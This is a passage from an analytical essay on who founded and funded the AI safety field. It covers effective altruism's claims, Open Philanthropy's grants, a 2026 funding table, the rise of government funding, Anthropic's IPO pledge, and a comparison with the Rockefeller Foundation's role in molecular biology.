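### The claim that effective altruism founded the field

A different claim credits the effective altruism movement. Weiss-Blatt quotes Scott Alexander's boast, in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), that the movement "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing". Alexander was writing just after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, when critics were saying that effective altruism had never done anything except endorse Sam Bankman-Fried and bungle that attempt. He replied with a long list of accomplishments, from saving about 200,000 lives to donating a few hundred kidneys.

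His evidence about AI safety mainly concerns the field's progress. He names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Altman and Bill Gates among hundreds of people who had endorsed it, and in nearby entries he credits the movement with technical advances and influence over legislation. This shows that AI safety had gained standing by 2023, but not who started the field.

The dates count against his claim if "effective altruism" means the movement of that name. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces the movement to two Oxford nonprofits, Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011. The Singularity Institute was already nine years old when Giving What We Can began. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* finds earlier roots, including a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, but that essay is about famine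 relief. *Timeline of AI safety* says that AI safety's connections with the "nascent" movement were strengthening in 2013, which suggests that the movement did not found the field. Ngo wonders whether effective altruism's "takeover" of AI safety drove away the kind of people who could found a movement.

Alexander said he counted anything as effective altruism's accomplishment if the movement "either provided the funding or did the work", and that he was slightly conflating it with rationalism and "AI doomerism". The claim that the three together founded the field is close to true, since they include Yudkowsky's circle, but "from nothing" overlooks the earlier work of Good and Vinge.

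His counting rule causes a more serious problem for insiders who want to use the claim against the critics. If paying for work counts as founding a field, much of what Alexander credits to effective altruism is work that Weiss-Blatt credits to Moskovitz and Tuna. The two would disagree mainly about whether the grants that funded it were good.

In a discussion of Alexander's essay, Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasting, objected that Alexander had listed helping to found Anthropic and developing a training method behind ChatGPT as accomplishments, although people in AI safety disagreed about whether these had done more good than harm.

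### Whether money selects among ideas

Even if every important idea came before the money, donors could still have decided which ideas the field developed. Ngo makes a version of this argument in *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment. Early rationalists hoped for a new science of intelligence. The main surviving part of that effort is agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. MIRI specialised in it. Ngo writes that alignment began moving towards "a more pragmatic and empirical approach" around the time OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active in the field.

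The early grants fit this story. By Ngo's account, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, partly to repay it for the time it had spent answering the grantmaker's questions, and gave Russell's centre about ten times as much. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million, eight times what MIRI received. One reason Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy gave was that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so was unlikely to bring new people into the field. Ngo objects that Open Philanthropy was relying on the judgment of researchers, most of whom did not yet take the danger seriously.

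The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes a more direct kind of selection. It says Open Philanthropy staff described two of the organization's researchers as representative of the views that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. One researcher, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated in 2020 that AI as capable as people was probably about 30 years away. The other, Joe Carlsmith, had put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Anyone who accepted both figures would find MIRI's case for urgency weak. This account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but a grantmaker's beliefs about AI very likely affect its grants.

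Applicants can also adapt to funders' preferences before anyone refuses them. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread started by Luke Muehlhauser, argues that Good Ventures has little interest in funding right-of-centre groups and that other funders reject most of the grants Open Philanthropy refers to them. Founders who expect this have a reason not to start such a group at all. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruist philanthropy's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and describe a broader pattern of "various and contested ambitions to direct knowledge production".

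Most of Ngo's evidence, though, concerns what happened inside AI companies. He traces the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others worked on it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It also made chatbots far more useful. OpenAI reported that its testers preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained without RLHF. Safety researchers applied the method to language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ngo argues that their work led fairly directly to ChatGPT and its rivals. He writes that the better supervision RLHF was supposed to lead to mostly never came.

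If he is right, companies developed the part of the programme that improved their products and neglected the rest. This is a clear case of funding affecting which ideas were developed, but most of that funding was commercial. Philanthropists were involved mainly through the OpenAI grant. Ngo cites a report that OpenAI received only $133 million of the $1 billion its backers had announced, which would make Open Philanthropy's $30 million more than a fifth of its charitable funding.

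There are several good replies to Ngo. Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing alignment research by 2013, so the winning approach was also an insider's idea that preceded the large grants. It may also have won on its merits. Christiano bet that people could build very capable AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and Ngo concedes that Christiano has been right so far. Even without Open Philanthropy, the success of language models would probably have drawn researchers to study them.

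It is also uncertain whether agent foundations deserved more money. Ngo, who now works on it, admits that readers could see him as promoting his own field, but says he was dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. One early contributor replied that it was an "extremely fun" area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI that companies are building. Dai went further, saying that extra money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. When Ngo asked for evidence, Dai cited a plan from about 2013 that MIRI had not clearly withdrawn, along with what a former employee had told him. But someone who had spent years around MIRI's researchers remembered the plan as solving technical problems and building a public field.

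Ngo doesn't put all the blame on money either. He joined OpenAI partly for its prestige and its closeness to power, and thinks that fear of offending powerful people kept many researchers from criticising it. Some of the researchers he criticises may have sincerely believed that working with larger models was the best way to make them safe.

### The blame that comes with the credit

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor accepts most of the insiders' history but draws a much less flattering conclusion from it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), he argues that people who feared superintelligent AI persuaded entrepreneurs that it was possible and enormously powerful, which inspired them to build it. He cites Thiel's and Tallinn's investments in DeepMind, Musk's part in founding OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and the investment by Bankman-Fried's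 exchange in Anthropic. He adds that from 2015 to 2022 the leaders of AI companies were welcome to speak and recruit at effective altruist conferences.

He says he foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether warning the public about AI might encourage people to build it faster. He says both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is his own recollection, published 12 years later, but Tallinn's description of Anthropic as "proliferation" shows that at least one donor understood the danger and invested anyway.

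Landau-Taylor's funding history is wrong or too simple in places. He calls FLI an Open Philanthropy-funded organisation when he describes its 2015 conference, but Tallinn paid for the conference, and Open Philanthropy's first large AI safety grant came seven months later. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Yudkowsky's endorsement of DeepMind carried weight with Thiel because Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before, but Thiel's colleague Luke Nosek was the driving force behind their fund's first investment in it. One reader who replied to Landau-Taylor on LessWrong called his section on technological forecasting among the worst things he had written, but that criticism doesn't affect his account of who funded whom.

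Oliver Habryka, who helped design Tallinn's grantmaking process, agrees with much of that account. In a passage the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he wrote that alignment ideas and the communities around them had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought they had probably brought advanced AI a good deal closer, and he would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though he was uncertain. Cowen, who was happier about the result, wrote that "so often ideas lie behind technology".

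Cowen also offered an explanation that gives less credit to both thinkers and donors. He argued that interest in funding AI safety depends on progress in AI: "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." Taken literally, this is false, because Thiel and Tallinn were donating when AI was still unimpressive. It is more plausible as an explanation for the large grants that began in 2015, after deep learning had produced striking results.

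The usual reply to Landau-Taylor, which Kiely made about OpenAI, is that companies would have built powerful AI anyway. But this also weakens the insiders' claim to have influenced events. If Bostrom's book led Musk to give $10 million for safety research, it may also have helped lead him to give $38 million to OpenAI.

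## What the dates and sums show

Insiders say the ideas behind AI safety came before the money, and critics say the field became large only when rich people paid for it. Most of the dates so far fit both claims. Records of many grants and papers can test them further by showing whether the grants or the papers came first in particular kinds of research.

### A table of 323 events

The 2026 history that calls Open Philanthropy "the donor that started it all" is based on an unusually large record of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations. Its author sorted the events into 18 research directions, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer, and governance, the study of laws, standards and institutions for controlling AI. To estimate how much attention each direction received, the author searched arXiv,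 an online archive of scientific papers, for phrases typical of that direction and counted the results for each year.

The table lists almost no money before 2014, about $128 million in itemised grants from 2014 to 2019, and about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. At first sight, this supports the insiders' account of the order of events and the critics' account of growth.

But the early gap comes partly from what the author collected. The table starts five years after the Singularity Institute was founded and lists the institute under 2005, the year it turned to the risks of AI. That date is defensible, but it doesn't explain why Thiel's gifts, which began that December, are missing. The author's figures for each funder add up to the full $763.6 million without him. Musk has no entry either, so his 2015 gift presumably appears under FLI. Tallinn has $5 million under his own name and $144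 million under the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose total includes grants for other causes.

Adding Thiel's $1.6 million would raise the total by only 0.2%, yet he once supplied between a third and a half of the income of the field's oldest organisation. Early gifts count for little in a 20-year total, even if the recipient badly needed them.

About two-thirds of the $128 million seems to come from two Open Philanthropy grants, $55 million for the Georgetown centre and $30 million for OpenAI. The centre also studies other technologies, and OpenAI spent most of its money on building AI, so AI safety research received much less than $128 million in those years.

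### Papers without grants, and grants without papers

The most surprising finding is that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grant funding, based on the average number of papers per dollar across the field. If that average were 10 papers per $1 million, a research direction with $1 million in grants would be expected to have 10 papers, so one that had 370 would have 37 times the expected number.

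Interpretability received only $1.04 million in recorded grants, while the yearly number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The grant total excludes the salaries that companies pay to many interpretability researchers. It also excludes investments, which are counted separately because investors expect a return. One interpretability company, Goodfire, raised $50 million from investors, almost 50 times the recorded grants for the whole subject. General grants to laboratories may also have paid for interpretability work without being recorded under that heading.

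Governance shows the opposite pattern, with money ahead of publications, partly because arXiv is a poor place to look for policy work. The licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott of RAND sent to congressional staff in 2023 may have mattered more than many papers, but a search of arXiv would not have found it.

The author also reports that yearly governance funding rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The published figures skip 2019, the year of the Georgetown grant, and seem to leave that grant out of later years too. Spread evenly over its five years, the grant would add $11 million a year. Funding would then have slightly more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, from $12.5 million to $29.4 million, compared with a twelvefold rise without the grant.

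Some of the growth in papers is also illusory, because the author widened the searches several times and concedes that this accounts for much of the apparent rise in individual directions. A stricter search, which counts each paper once, finds 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. That is a large increase, even if some researchers merely started to describe ordinary work as safety research.

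It came after Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on technical safety had peaked in 2021. Grants can take years to produce papers, and some authors had probably entered the field through donor-funded programmes. Still, if the field had depended on its largest donor as heavily in 2024 as in 2017, the fall in that donor's spending would probably have slowed it more.

### Yearly spending

Estimates of the whole field's yearly spending, which was far lower then than it is now, fill part of the gap before 2015. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) estimated that the field spent about $6.6 million in 2016 and $3.3 million in 2015. The 2015 figure was roughly twice the previous year's, which implies about $1.7 million for 2014.

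The early donors look more important when their gifts are compared with the field's spending in 2014 than with the $763.6 million total. Thiel's gifts over about ten years came to roughly what the entire field spent in 2014. Musk's $10 million was about six times that year's spending. FLI could spend $2 million a year of Musk's money on its first round of grants, which was still more than the entire field had spent in 2014.

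Musk did not start the growth, however. Most of the increase in 2015 came from MIRI and from company researchers who were beginning to take an interest. FLI announced its grant winners only that July, and the grants mainly affected spending in 2016, when they led to more small technical projects.

By 2016, companies already paid for a significant part of the work, especially Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. Counting their spending can exaggerate the field's growth. If a researcher leaves an institute that pays $80,000 and joins a company that pays $300,000, the field's spending rises by $220,000, but the number of researchers stays the same. Several important researchers made such moves. Farquhar warned in the AI Impacts version of his post, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), that other measures, such as the number of people at work, may matter more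 than funding.

Farquhar's total for 2016 is almost the same as Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical safety that year, $6.56 million, but the two figures measure different things. Farquhar estimated what people spent during the year, whereas Open Philanthropy's figure includes all $5.5 million of the Berkeley grant, most of which the centre would spend later. Farquhar also found that MIRI received the largest share, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016. The similar totals therefore don't show that one couple paid for the entire field.

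Stephen McAleese's later *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* started from Farquhar's and other past estimates and used grant data to improve them, so agreement between the two about the early years would only weakly confirm the figures. McAleese wanted a large and thriving community of AI safety workers and called funding "an important prerequisite" for one. Critics make a similar point about the field's size, but McAleese thinks the growth is good.

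The 2026 history repeats an estimate of about $40 million for 2019, six times Farquhar's figure for 2016. The estimates may not cover exactly the same work, but different definitions alone can't explain such a large difference. Spending was therefore doubling before Open Philanthropy's large grants began, and it grew by much larger amounts afterwards.

The four donors also did not all support the field at the same time. *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2015 as apparently the last year Thiel donated, just as Musk and Open Philanthropy were beginning. In 2017, several people who had become rich from rising cryptocurrency prices donated to MIRI. This is modest evidence that the field could replace one donor with another by then, but we can infer little from it about December 2005, when Thiel began to give.

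### Three directions compared

The order of events differs between research directions. The table compares three, taking $1 million as the threshold for a large grant.

| Direction | First key text | First organisation | First large grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2001, Yudkowsky's treatise on Friendly AI | 2000, Singularity Institute | 2017, $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy to MIRI |
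| Interpretability | 2020, "Circuits", by Chris Olah and colleagues | 2021, Anthropic | None clearly on record; all recorded grants total $1.04 million |
| Governance | 2004, Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* | 2015, a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy | 2015, $1.5 million from FLI for the same centre |

Other choices are possible, especially for the first text. *Timeline of AI safety* includes a 1966 book by Cecil Maxwell, who predicted that nations would have to surrender control to machines or submit to nations that had done so. In a 1979 book, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the challenge of giving machines the same goals as people. Almost every research direction has a precursor this old, so the claim that ideas came before money is nearly impossible to disprove. A harder test is whether a group of people was already developing the ideas when the money arrived.

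Agent foundations passes that test. Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed MIRI, had been working for five years when Thiel first gave money and for 17 when it got its first large grant. The insiders' case is a little weaker if the research direction is dated from 2013, when MIRI turned to formal mathematics, because Thiel had by then paid for a good part of the institute's work.

Interpretability looks even more independent of philanthropy. Computer scientists had long tried to understand neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, but "Circuits" set out much of the approach safety researchers later followed. Olah was working at OpenAI when it appeared. He then co-founded Anthropic, where he heads interpretability research, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

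Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and a count of grants would not include that money. But the research group they backed already existed in large part, and later investors put far more into the company, for commercial reasons.

Governance fits the critics' account best. No community formed around Posner's book, and the Oxford and Cambridge centre existed because FLI funded it with Musk's money. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, did not publish a full research agenda for the subject until 2018. Open Philanthropy then paid to found the Georgetown centre in 2019 and supported the Horizon fellowships from the start. Donors did not supply the original idea, since Bostrom had been thinking about policy for years before the 2015 grant, but they paid to set up organisations before there was much research for them to build on.

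### Governments as funders

From 2023, governments became major funders of AI safety. The United Kingdom started with £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. That was almost as much as the total of all grants the 2026 history records from 2014 to 2019. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, set aside £59 million for a separate programme. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union also provided money.

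Over the whole period, the table records about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments. But nearly all the government money is recent, while philanthropists' recorded grants since the start of 2022 total only about $229 million. This fits the history's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The two sums are not quite comparable. The government sum includes budgets that officials have announced but not yet spent. Canada's contribution is spread over five years and Australia's over four. The private sum is incomplete, because it includes only $177 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy, whose annual totals add up to about $305 million. With those totals, the governments' lead could be small or might disappear. The categories also overlap. Open Philanthropy provided about $5 million of a $20 million National Science Foundation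 programme that the table counts as government money.

Donors had helped train people whom governments could hire or consult, though ChatGPT probably did more to create the demand for them. Without those donors, officials would probably still have wanted to test powerful AI systems, but they might have had fewer specialists and worried less about extinction.

Governments have since changed what the money is for. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the British institute's recent work has been on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The donors helped build a field able to advise governments, but they could not make governments keep its priorities.

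### Fortunes from inside the field

The newest potential donors come from Anthropic, an AI company founded by people in the field. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. One of them, Dario Amodei, advised Open Philanthropy and reviewed applications for Musk's grants before starting the company, so he belonged to the field long before he was rich.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the co-founders' combined stake at about 10%.

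KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that shares closed below $83 for the first time on their fourth day of trading. The price has moved a great deal since the offering, so the table values the pledge at prices from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).

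| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19th, offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 25th, low point | $73.85 | About $100 billion |
| 30th, close | $106.45 | About $144 billion |

The pledge's value therefore rose by about $44 billion in five days, while Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion to all causes since 2014. These swings support Stan's worry about scrutiny that depends on AI companies' share prices.

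Very little of this money has reached a charity yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have not said how much they will give to AI safety, and charities that work on poverty and animal welfare also hope to benefit. Pledges do not reliably predict payments, as Musk's unpaid promise to OpenAI shows. But even 1% of the founders' pledge, valued at the offer price, would be $1.1 billion, more than all the grants in the 2026 history combined.

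Anthropic itself has pledged to put at least 5% of its shares into a public-benefit fund, according to *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026). It also matches employees' gifts of shares.

Some donors have already changed their plans. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. That decision mainly affects global health. For AI safety, the clearest effect so far is on expectations. An organisation that hires now because it expects gifts in 2027 could run short of money if the shares fall.

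This wealth makes it harder to separate donors from insiders. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments reached Tallinn and Moskovitz's advisers, Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders may now become the field's largest donors. Insiders can say that ideas led to this money too, and critics can reply that earlier donors helped create the later ones, but both explanations leave out the customers and commercial investors who made Anthropic so valuable.

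The founders' inside knowledge comes with a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic wants independent bodies with no financial interest in the company to review its safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the revision of its safety policy, has noted that the company's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews. Transformer's publisher gets most of its support for the site from Coefficient Giving.

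Transformer also describes groups such as MIRI and PauseAI, which want to stop or slow the development of AI, as unlikely to get much of the money. If so, the new donors would favour the parts of the field that can accept Anthropic's work. That would be a clearer case of donors selecting among ideas than anything in Thiel's giving, though nobody can check the prediction until the new donors have made their grants.

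Some people in AI safety would deny that the fortune belongs to their field. On the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. An open letter that week called the listing a "reckless attempt to amass power".

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Historians have had a similar argument about molecular biology, the study of life at the level of molecules such as proteins and DNA. In 1932 Warren Weaver, who had trained in mathematics and physics, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's work in the natural sciences. He paid for biologists to use tools and methods from physics and chemistry. The foundation called this programme "molecular biology" in its report for 1938, 15 years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA.

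Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation has a stronger claim to having created a field than any of the four AI donors. He gave molecular biology its name, and the foundation supported several of its later leaders, including the chemist Linus Pauling in California and Max Perutz, who studied protein structure in Cambridge. In a 1976 article, the historian of science Robert Kohler presented Weaver as an active manager of science who chose people and methods and kept in close touch with the researchers he funded.

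In 1982 another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, argued that the foundation's policy had mostly moved techniques from the physical sciences into biology, and that historians had given the foundation too much credit for the discipline that emerged later. She also noted that in the 1930s a group around the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham wanted an institute that would bring biology together with mathematics, physics and chemistry, and that the foundation declined to fund it. If Needham's group had the more original programme, Weaver could have funded many future leaders and still have held back some of the ideas.

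Several scholars replied to her in 1984. Part of the argument was about definitions, because the foundation's importance depends on whether molecular biology means a set of techniques or a theory of how genes work. Arguments about whether a donor "created" AI safety are also partly about definitions.

Both sides broadly accepted the size and dates of the grants, so these could not settle the question. The argument progressed because historians read the foundation's archives, including its officers' diaries, their letters to scientists and the files on rejected proposals. From these records they could learn what a scientist had planned before meeting Weaver, how the plan changed during discussions about money, and what happened to scientists who got none. Later historians asked less often whether the foundation had created the field and more often which kinds of biology it had favoured.

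For AI safety, some of this evidence is already public. Karnofsky published his early exchanges with Tallinn and the Singularity Institute, and lawsuits have made many of OpenAI's founding emails public. Far less is known about the people donors turned down. FLI rejected about 260 applicants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy funded about eight projects that had just missed the cutoff. A historian with the full list could compare those eight with the next eight, and find out how many of the researchers who got nothing went on to work on AI safety anyway.
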